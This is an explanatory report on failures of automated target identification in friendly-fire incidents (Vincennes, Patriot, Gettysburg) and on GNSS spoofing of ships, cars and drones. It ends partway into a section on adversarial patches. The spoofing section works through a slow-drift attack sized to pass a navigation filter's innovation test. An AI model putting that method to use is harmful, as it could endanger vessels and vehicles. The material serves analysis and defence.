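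With these figures, the odds are 2/98 × 0.95/0.02 = 0.97, which is again a probability of 49%. The fraction 0.95/0.02 measures how strongly the sign points to an attacker. If airliners show the sign as often as attackers do, the fraction is 1 and the sign is not evidence either way.

The chance that a flagged track is hostile depends heavily on how common hostile tracks are. With the same detector, a flag is right 92% of the time if 20 tracks in 100 are hostile, but only 9% of the time if two in 1,000 are. In an earlier example, the relative harm of the two errors set the threshold for firing at a 91% chance that the track was hostile. To reach that threshold when two tracks in 100 are hostile, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless track in 500.

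A second sign with the same error rates would raise the probability from 49% to 98% if its errors were independent of the first sign's, but they often aren't. If one operator announces a wrong identification and three colleagues repeat it, the captain's four reports amount to only one piece of evidence.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain decided to fire while he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment around the control room.

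Navy analysts recovered the ship's data tapes, which allowed investigators to compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew reported or later remembered:

| Time (GMT) | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away, civil IFF code 6760 | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Same code; 6,160 feet at 34 miles | A military code, 1100; possible F-14 |
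| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Iranian F-14, to be engaged at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, as the first missile left | 6,000 to 10,000 feet |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The identification operator questioned a contact by selecting it on a console, but the range window in which the equipment accepted replies did not move with the contact. The operator left the window near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The air that day bent radio waves along the sea surface, so the equipment could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airfield, which the air force shared with airlines. Aegis itself never attached the military code to the airliner's track, so investigators attributed the error to the operator. The design made that error easy to make, however,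 and they recommended a mode that would move the window with the selected aircraft.

The altitude error has no such explanation. The airliner climbed throughout, and the display of the operator who kept announcing a descent would have shown this. The investigators suggested that he may have mistaken the decreasing range for a decreasing altitude, or that stress may have led him to fit the data to an attack he already expected, which the Navy's medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. The large screens the captain relied on could not show live altitude. One remembered figure, 7,800 feet, matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was already falling.

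Correlation created a further hazard by changing the airliner's track number on the data link from 4474 to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away. Investigators ruled out a mix-up because they found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's link number in the critical period, but that does not quite rule out somebody looking up the old number.

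Several of the other signs were weak evidence of a threat, because each would be unremarkable for an airliner. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers. They also judged the warnings too vague for a pilot to tell which aircraft they addressed. The captain thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. The flight did not match the timetable in the control room because it had left 27 minutes late.

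The crew's experience may also have led them to underestimate how common airliners were. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Yet one control centre in the region handled 1,775 commercial flights in one week. The challenged aircraft were mostly military because crews chose which aircraft to challenge.

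The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a civilian flight. His judgment was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but he also gave weight to the absence of any fighter radar signal and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, both of which applied equally to the *Vincennes*. One officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

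The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about the altitude reports. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report may have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist's view fits the evidence better. The investigators called altitude one of the most useful signs of harmless intent, and wrote that a captain who had used only the combat system's data might not have fired. Because these were all American officers judging an American ship, the tapes are much firmer evidence than their findings of no culpable conduct.

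### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. The batteries had human operators, but software did much more of the identifying than it had on the *Vincennes*. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the system and its crews worked together, reports that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

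According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and had no assigned role against aircraft. Each of these wrong labels therefore put a friendly aircraft into one of the two classes that crews were there to shoot at.

The board found that Mode IV, the encrypted IFF, "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. According to The Register's (2004) summary, the British inquiry linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's IFF and to inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology. Patriot batteries, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not reliably share or correlate tracks, and the board described a battery as potentially "very much alone".

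The base rate was even less favourable than in the worked example. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot units wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice, or about once every 20,500 sorties (0.005%), but those two errors made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American batteries. Keeping friendly aircraft below 1% of engagements, with the same nine missiles, would have required an error rate more than 20 times lower. Sorties are a rough denominator, because one flight might pass several batteries or none, and the board put the number of possible observations in the millions. The 18% is also rough, because with only 11 engagements the result is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

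Hawley traces the operators' trust in the labels to decisions others made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Crews practised fixed drills, and their units often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill in keeping track of everything else in the sky.

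Both Hawley and the board wanted operators to have more control, though the board recognized that a heavy missile attack may leave no time for anything but automatic operation. In Iraq in 2003, nine missiles arrived over about 30 days. Crews were following a protocol built for mass attack, so they gave up human checking for speed they seldom needed. However, a person who approves whatever the software recommends adds little, and Hawley does not count that as effective control.

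In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after the aircraft's crew mistook it for an enemy missile site. Human crews can mistake friendly forces for enemies even when they aren't relying on Patriot software.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the crewed Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet whose two crew had ejected moments earlier. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025.

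The carrier's strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that night, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Hostile tracks were therefore much more common than in an ordinary week, and the crew could reasonably expect more. A jet coming in to land also resembles a cruise missile in that both fly low and towards the ships.

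The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest public account of the equipment faults. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system intermittently showed out-of-date replies, failed to display some Mode 5 replies, and failed to match replies to tracks from the network that pools radar data across the fleet. The Link 16 data link had been degraded for weeks. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

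According to Air Force Times, Link 16 went down completely for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shots. That outage alone can't explain the mistake. The investigation also cites a continuing fault with the messages aircraft use to report their own positions.

According to The War Zone, nobody had properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command, and the people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew then identified the first as an anti-ship cruise missile. If the operators had known that IFF was down, they could have disregarded the missing reply, but without that knowledge they had every reason to treat it as a warning.

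Eyer, writing before the Navy released its findings, says an operator did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. By his account, the radar then lost the jet during the helicopter landing and picked it up again as a new contact, which somebody labelled a missile. The published findings confirm the reduced radar coverage but not the rest of his account. If he is right, the failure resembles the Uber crash in Tempe, where the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it relabelled her.

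Others in the strike group had correct information. At about the time of the first shot, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a missile, and someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The *Gettysburg* fired both shots within about a minute. The battle watch captain, who could have stopped the engagement, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

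The Navy's public explanation focuses on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training with the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors did not press their doubts hard enough), and poor cohesion across the group. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators also held the captain responsible because they found that the decision to fire was wrong given the information available to the ship as a whole. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

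The summary leaves out the equipment, although Navy officers discussed it openly with reporters. One said the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. There is a fair argument for the Navy's emphasis, because more than 30 of its warships had taken part in the fighting, and if the software fault was common to the fleet, something else must help to explain why this ship fired on its own side. But the equipment failed first and the crew then trusted its output, so better training would have helped only if someone had told the watch about the fault or they had known how to check for it.

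### Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six aircrew ejected safely. US Central Command announced the same day that Kuwaiti "air defenses" had shot them down by mistake (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Readers could easily take "air defenses" to mean ground-based missiles and group the incident with mistaken shootdowns by systems such as Patriot.

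A day later, people familiar with the incident said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that they suspected at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six aircrew suggested heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Images on social media appeared to show one of the jets without its two tail fins. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

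As of 3 March the cause was still under investigation, and the fighter theory rested on unnamed sources. If it is correct, the central question is why a pilot fired on aircraft that a visual check should have identified, and the case provides little evidence about automated classification on the ground. Early labels such as "air defence failure" are too broad to show which part of the process went wrong.

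### Target recognition by learned vision

The systems in the incidents above relied on radar tracks, coded replies and data links. Many newer drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, use cameras and neural networks instead. Bondar and Mande found that such target recognition is already routine in Ukraine.

In a common arrangement, the network draws boxes around possible targets, an operator chooses one, and software follows it through the final approach, when jamming may have cut the video link. The operator may choose the wrong object, perhaps because the network mislabelled it, or the software may switch from the chosen object to something beside it. Even correctly recognizing a T-72 tank on camera does not establish whose it is, because Russia and Ukraine both use them.

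Very little public data shows how often these systems err. Militaries have reason to keep error rates secret, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness. Manufacturers tend to quote hit rates, which measure how often a drone reaches the object it was sent to attack. A strike on an ambulance mistaken for a target can therefore count as a hit. To calculate the chance that a flagged object is a legitimate target, an outsider would need to know what share of harmless objects the network wrongly flags and how many harmless objects it processes for each real target.

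Measuring a low error rate also takes a lot of testing. If a network makes no mistakes on n harmless objects, a tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To show that the network wrongly flags fewer than one in 500, the tester would need about 1,500 varied examples without an error, and the result would hold only for similar scenery, weather and vehicles. Decoys and camouflage would require separate tests.

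Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued that the amount of harm depends on how long a weapon keeps failing before a person can intervene. If a human approves each shot, the failure can stop after one. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and so could every other weapon with the same software. Scharre was arguing from design and had no error rates for learned recognition to support the claim. The *Gettysburg*'s crew fired a second time within about a minute, which shows that human approval doesn't always limit a failure to one shot. Scharre's point about shared software is harder to dispute, since thousands of drones may carry the same network and therefore the same blind spots.

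Investigating such errors may be difficult even for the military that launched the weapon. Analysts could reconstruct the *Vincennes* engagement second by second because the ship and its tapes survived. A loitering munition usually destroys its camera and computer when it strikes, so the evidence is lost unless the munition has already transmitted its images and its score for each object.

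## False and blocked satellite positioning

A machine that correctly recognizes everything around it can still fail if it miscalculates its own position. Most ships and drones, and many cars, get their position at least partly from GNSS. The best-documented failures involve crewed ships.

### Position from travel times

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time on its atomic clock and data on its orbit. A receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so the signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to arrive. A timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

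The receiver's own clock is much less accurate than the satellites', and its error affects every distance equally. The measured distance to satellite i is therefore

ρᵢ = |**x** − **s**ᵢ| + cb

where **x** is the receiver's position, **s**ᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs at least four satellites. With five or more, it can also check whether all the distances agree on one position, which usually exposes a single faulty satellite.

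That check does not expose a spoofer who imitates the whole set of signals consistently. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna. Most civilian GPS signals carry no encryption or signature, and their format is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. The genuine signals are so faint that a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them.

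Because all of the false signals come from a single antenna, they travel the same path to a given receiver and are delayed equally. An equal delay changes only the receiver's computed clock error b, so the computed position depends only on the differences between the signals, which the spoofer sets. Every receiver that accepts the signals therefore computes the same false position, wherever it is, and ships many kilometres apart can all appear at one airport.

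A jammed receiver usually gives some warning. It loses satellites, and its position becomes less accurate. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) recorded this loss of accuracy at the Jammertest exercise in Norway. Other software can detect these signs and switch to another source of position data. But a spoofed receiver may still report plenty of satellites and a strong signal.

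At White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the US Army has treated jamming as less dangerous than spoofing. Some tests in the region involve spoofed signals, and the Army placed powerful jammers around the range to keep those signals from misleading civilian aircraft, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). Losing GPS can also be dangerous, and the NTSB is investigating whether jamming near the range contributed to the fatal crash of a crewed medical plane in May 2026.

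### A drift too slow for the innovation test

Most autonomous systems check each GNSS position before using it. A filter predicts the machine's position from its last estimated position and its motion. If the gap between the reading and the prediction, called the innovation, is too large, the filter discards the reading. Otherwise it moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading.

Suppose a filter updates once a second, rejects innovations over 10 metres and corrects 10% of any smaller difference. It would reject a sudden false jump of 900 metres. An attacker could instead start at the true position and let the false one drift away by 0.5 metres per update. Leaving out noise and assuming that the motion sensors are perfect, the innovation ν changes from one update to the next as

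νₖ₊₁ = 0.9νₖ + 0.5

The innovation stops growing when the 10% correction equals the 0.5 metres of new drift, which happens at 5 metres.

| Time | False drift | Innovation | Error in the filter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 m |
| 10 seconds | 5 m | 3.3 m | 2.1 m |
| 1 minute | 30 m | 5.0 m | 25.5 m |
| 30 minutes | 900 m | 5.0 m | 895.5 m |

The innovation never exceeds half the limit, so every reading passes, and after 30 minutes the estimate is about 900 metres off. An autopilot holding a straight course would steer left to cancel a false drift to the right. The ship would end up 900 metres left of its route while the screen showed it on course.

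In general, the innovation settles at the drift per update divided by the fraction of the innovation that the filter corrects each time. Any drift under 1 metre a second would pass this test. For drones, *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives a related bound on the size of the innovation from the largest error in the estimate and the largest disturbance to the GNSS reading. A spoofer who keeps both small stays within the range that the filter expects.

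Lowering the limit to 4 metres would detect the drift in the example after 16 seconds, but it would also reject many genuine readings, since ordinary GNSS errors can reach several metres. An attacker could respond by shifting the false position more slowly. Estimating velocity as well as position can weaken the test further, because the filter may process the steady drift as real motion. The innovation then shrinks towards zero unless data from another sensor contradict that motion.

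Examining many innovations together works better, because random noise pushes them in all directions while the drift keeps pushing them the same way. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a monitor that smooths a drone's innovations over time and could catch a slow drift in recorded data. Its designers tuned it to raise a false alarm in 5% of runs without an attack. When they tested it on ten other attack-free runs, it raised a false alarm in one. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%.

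### Spoofing in worldwide ship traffic

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched for spoofing in AIS data collected from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. AIS data can reveal spoofing because a ship's transponder broadcasts the position its GNSS receiver computes, even if that position is false.

The software first examined each ship separately, predicting its next position by assuming constant speed and heading. A report counted as anomalous if it was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. An episode required at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window to be anomalous and ended after two hours without an anomaly.

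This produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of the total. Together they lasted 31,328 hours, with a median of 40 minutes. Some came from faulty transponders, several ships using the same identity number, or crews falsifying their own positions, rather than from spoofing.

To separate these from outside interference, the software looked for ships whose reported positions became abnormal in the same area at the same time. For each episode, it drew a line from the ship's last normal position to its first normal position afterward, then grouped the places where lines from different ships crossed. It discarded ships whose episodes never overlapped with another ship's in place and time. This left 31 persistent hotspots.

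Ships appeared to jump onto long, straight tracks in 14 of the hotspots and to sail in near-perfect circles in 11. Near Israel, many ships appeared to be at Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan, probably because of signals meant for drones or missiles. The remaining five hotspots had no clear pattern.

The researchers rated 13 hotspots as corroborated by outside evidence, including four in the Black Sea and six in East Asian seas. Another nine had a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation. These two groups make up the 22 hotspots with strong evidence of spoofing. The evidence for the remaining nine, mostly on rivers in China and Russia, is only suggestive. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and were not blinded.

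The nine unconfirmed cases deserve more caution than the 13 corroborated ones. In the Gulf of Mexico, almost 200 ships appeared to jump thousands of kilometres due north, south, east or west at the same time on 31 December 2024. Corrupted data could also produce such jumps, which change only latitude or only longitude. The researchers found the same pattern in public data from NOAA, the US ocean agency, so a fault in their commercial feed is a less likely explanation. The strict rules flagged only 13 vessels in the Gulf, while a looser count that included any anomalous report flagged 1,196.

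No onboard records exist at this scale to check the results against, so the validation is indirect. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, the software flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels and never more than 1%. A typical hotspot included ships from 30 flag states, so coordinated deception by crews is unlikely. The researchers found all 31 hotspots every time they varied the 5-kilometre limit between 2 and 10 kilometres, but some of the smallest disappeared when they varied other settings.

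Raymaker and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their rules leave out displacements under 5 kilometres, episodes under 30 minutes, interference that affects less than 70% of reports and attacks on a single ship. The 5-kilometre rule is an innovation test with a very loose limit, so it would not flag the 900-metre drift in the earlier example. These exclusions mean the software can miss real spoofing, but the count could still be too high if some hotspots turn out to have another cause.

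### *MSC Antonia* and *Front Eagle*, 2025

On 10 May 2025 the crewed container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah while crossing the Red Sea from Sudan. The evidence of interference in the area is strong. A day earlier, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which relays security warnings to merchant ships, said several vessels had reported GPS disruption lasting hours, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The *Antonia*'s AIS track had also jumped onto a straight line before the grounding. Raymaker and colleagues found false tracks near Port Sudan in January 2025 on the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. One belonged to the bulk carrier *Charmous*, and the reported positions of at least 11 other vessels nearby shifted in the same way.

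It is less certain whether the interference caused the grounding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the tracking companies Windward and Pole Star Global blamed spoofing, but that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed it. Raymaker and colleagues also blame the spoofing, although their data cannot show what happened on the bridge. An investigator would need to find out which position the crew or autopilot was using, and what the radar and echo sounder showed.

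The size of the false displacement does not settle the matter either. *Going dark* (2026), by the law firm HFW, says the ship appeared to be farther south than it was, and at one point 80 kilometres inland. A crew would be unlikely to steer by an inland position, but might well trust one that was wrong by a few hundred metres. The published evidence makes spoofing the most likely explanation but does not prove it.

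The case for blaming interference is much weaker for the *Front Eagle*, a crewed tanker carrying about two million barrels of crude oil. On 17 June 2025 it collided with the tanker *Adalynn* in the Gulf of Oman, and both ships caught fire. The *Front Eagle* was heading south at 13.1 knots when it turned right and hit the *Adalynn*'s port quarter, according to tracking data quoted by Marine Link.

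Windward reported sustained interference with the *Front Eagle*'s navigation earlier in the voyage. According to Lloyd's List, the ship's owner, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict and promised a full investigation. UKMTO saw no sign of hostile activity. These statements do not entirely rule out interference, because an accident can involve a false GPS position without being related to hostile action against the ship.

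Commentators have made stronger, conflicting claims about the role of interference. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* says that nobody has yet determined how much it contributed, but also that it "unquestionably played a role". HFW says it played no part in the collision itself. Neither offers evidence from the bridge. Radar measures the distance and bearing of another ship without GNSS, so a false position alone would not have hidden the *Adalynn*. A false position could have mattered if an autopilot following a GNSS route made the turn, but the published accounts do not establish that one did.

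### The Gulf and California, 2026

When war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel in 2026, interference in the Gulf spread quickly. Windward counted more than 1,100 affected vessels within 24 hours, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. Some of the false positions were at airports, and one was over a nuclear power plant. The interference continued through the year. A photo caption in Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (2026) put the number of ships affected by jamming at up to 1,000 a day in November.

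Humphreys thinks the main danger is that each ship's AIS transmitter broadcasts its false position to everyone else, rather than that captains lose track of their own positions, since an experienced crew can tell that a ship circling over land is an error. In normal times, 130 to 150 vessels a day pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest. With hundreds of false positions on the chart display, a captain has trouble working out where the other ships are and what they are about to do. Radar still detects nearby ships, but without a reliable AIS match it does not give their names or destinations.

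Interference also reaches ships far from any war. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages. Aircraft and fixed reference stations recorded problems within the same hour. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, show that one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Another vessel's AIS stopped transmitting for nearly an hour. All of the ships reached port safely. According to the minutes of the local harbour safety committee, the likely cause was a GPS test.

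Haley and Goward describe the jumps as consistent with spoofing or other disruption. The event included both outages and false positions, so one does not reliably rule out the other. This matters for Raymaker and colleagues' method because they assume that jamming produces gaps rather than consistent false tracks. They require 30 minutes of mostly anomalous reports, which gives some protection because the largest jumps off California lasted only a few minutes.

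### Ships that falsify their own AIS positions

A false AIS position can come from a deceived GNSS receiver, a crew deliberately broadcasting it, or other people broadcasting messages for a ship that does not exist. Shipping sources often call all three "AIS spoofing", which makes reports hard to compare.

SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* found that outside interference moved the reported position of the crewed tanker *Skipper* into a circling pattern for 33 minutes on 5 July 2025. A few hours later, the crew probably began deliberately broadcasting a false track. A satellite radar image taken early the next morning showed no vessel at the broadcast position, although the ship is 333 metres long. In November, the ship was at an oil terminal in Venezuela while its AIS showed it off Guyana.

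Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their positions, depending on how strictly they counted. A ship that switches AIS off attracts attention from insurers and ports. Broadcasting false positions keeps its record continuous and hides where it loads cargo.

In November 2026, AIS messages showed an Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan* sailing past an American naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the tanker had no permanent ship number and no record of earlier voyages, and that analysts thought it might not exist. An autonomous ship could compare such a message with its radar, but only within radar range. Even within range, a missing echo is weak evidence that the message is false if the reported vessel is a small boat in rough water.

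### Cars and drones

Cars can tolerate much less position error than ships. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, could take a car out of its lane. If a car relied entirely on the filter in the earlier example, the false drift would cause more than 0.29 metres of error within four seconds, with an innovation of under two metres.

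Self-driving cars seldom rely on GNSS that heavily. They often match camera or lidar data to a detailed map. Zhang and colleagues treat a false sensor reading as dangerous only if it dominates the fused estimate. But the weight given to each sensor can change. On a stretch of road with few distinctive features, map matching becomes less certain, and the fusion filter may give GNSS more weight when the car has less to check it against.

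Researchers have published several attacks on fused localization, including one by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *The Ghost Navigator*. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) argues that a spoofer can evade fusion filters entirely if the false route fits both the car's motion and the road network. This is difficult because the attacker often needs to know the car's location, route and destination, and the false route must have turns in the same places as the real one. The attack is easier in a city with a regular street grid than on a winding country road.

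*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the movement implied by GNSS with the movement that onboard sensors measure. Each GNSS reading may look plausible, but the mismatch grows as the false position drifts from the true one. A neural network trained on this mismatch detected both attacks in one dataset within four readings of their start. Two attacks are too few to estimate how often it would miss an attack.

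Small drones usually have no detailed map, so they depend more on GNSS for their overall position and use inertial sensors, and sometimes cameras, for short-term motion. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) tested the PX4 autopilot in a simulator and found that its estimated position followed the false GPS position away from the true one. The experiment inserted false values directly into the simulated data link, so it showed how the autopilot responds to a false position but not how hard it would be to deliver one by radio.

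Drones flying in a group can check for spoofing by measuring the distances between them, but an attack that shifts the whole group equally leaves those distances unchanged. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes using raw distance and frequency measurements instead. These could reveal a nearby transmitter because its direction and distance differ for each drone, while the satellites are so far away that their geometry is almost the same for all of them.

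### Defences and their limits

Signal authentication blocks the simplest forgeries. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, can add a cryptographic tag to its civilian messages, and a forger without the key cannot create a valid tag for a new message. However, the tag does not protect the signals' arrival times, which the receiver uses to calculate its position, so an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them later can still shift that position. Authentication also does not stop jamming, and it helps only receivers that can read the tags. Many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, according to Humphreys in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026).

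An antenna with several elements can measure the direction of each signal. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, so a dozen signals from one point near the horizon are almost certainly false. The antenna can reduce its sensitivity in that direction, which also works against jamming. It can do this for only a limited number of directions, so several transmitters in different places may overwhelm it. Scientific American reports that some newer ships and aircraft are beginning to carry resistant antennas, but that fitting them to existing fleets is slow and expensive.

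Inertial sensors provide a useful check only while their accumulated error stays small. In the 30-minute example, a constant acceleration error would have to stay under about 0.0006 metres per second squared to keep the accumulated error below the 900 metres of false drift. A ship can also compare its GNSS position with one calculated from its compass and its speed through the water. But a false drift of 0.5 metres a second is about one knot, the speed of an ordinary ocean current, so this check alone cannot distinguish the two.

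Landmarks avoid that problem because they do not drift. Admiralty (2025), the British publisher of nautical charts, advises crews to take bearings on known objects, lay the radar picture over the chart and compare the measured depth with the charted depth. Software on an uncrewed ship could do much of this. But there are no landmarks in mid-ocean, and where the seabed is flat, measuring the depth does little to narrow down the ship's position. Cars and drones can use cameras or lidar similarly, although fog can hide landmarks and attackers can deceive those sensors too.

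A cross-check is useful only if the second source is independent. The UK's Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 ship captains. According to GPS World's *RIN report*, the institute found that radars, radios, clocks and speed logs on modern ships often depend on GNSS, many of them unnecessarily. If a speed log takes its data from GNSS, the two will agree even when both are wrong. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason.

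Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency encouraged the shipping industry to review its contingency plans and maintain the skills to navigate without GNSS. But a captain who chairs the institute's navigation group argues that traditional techniques cannot solve the problem while GNSS is built into a ship's critical systems. Practice with a compass and radar helps a crew that knows its position is false, but it does not restore a radio or clock that has failed for the same reason. On an uncrewed ship, engineers would have to separate those systems in advance.

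Other radio signals could provide a more independent position. Zak Kassas, an electrical engineer at Ohio State University, uses transmissions from phone masts and communications satellites. During a military exercise with deliberate GPS jamming, his team used phone masts alone to navigate a ground vehicle for nearly five kilometres, with an error of a couple of metres. Phone masts are of little use far out at sea, so ships there would need the satellites. Even near land, crews may hesitate to use such alternatives. Humphreys warns that an insurer might refuse to pay after a collision if the crew had relied on a navigation device the insurer had not approved.

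## Altered objects and injected signals that deceive cameras, lidar and radar

An attacker who cannot shift a car's calculated position may still be able to change what the car detects around it. The attacker could alter something in the scene, for instance by sticking a printed pattern on a road sign, so that the camera takes an accurate picture but the software misreads it. The attacker could also send light or radio waves into a sensor, which makes the measurement wrong before any software interprets it. Better training may teach a network to ignore a printed pattern, but it can't recover an echo that the lidar never recorded.

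### Patterns that a network misreads

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a neural network label a photograph of a school bus an ostrich by editing pixels in the image file too slightly for a person to notice. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign and made a network read it as a speed limit sign. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were classifiers, which only choose a label for a picture. A driving system needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a busy scene. Detectors generally resist tiny pixel changes better than classifiers do, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026).

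To make an adversarial patch, an attacker runs the training process in reverse, leaving the network alone and adjusting the colours of the patch to increase the error. A patch that works in one photograph is of little use on a road, so the attacker maximizes the average error over many views:

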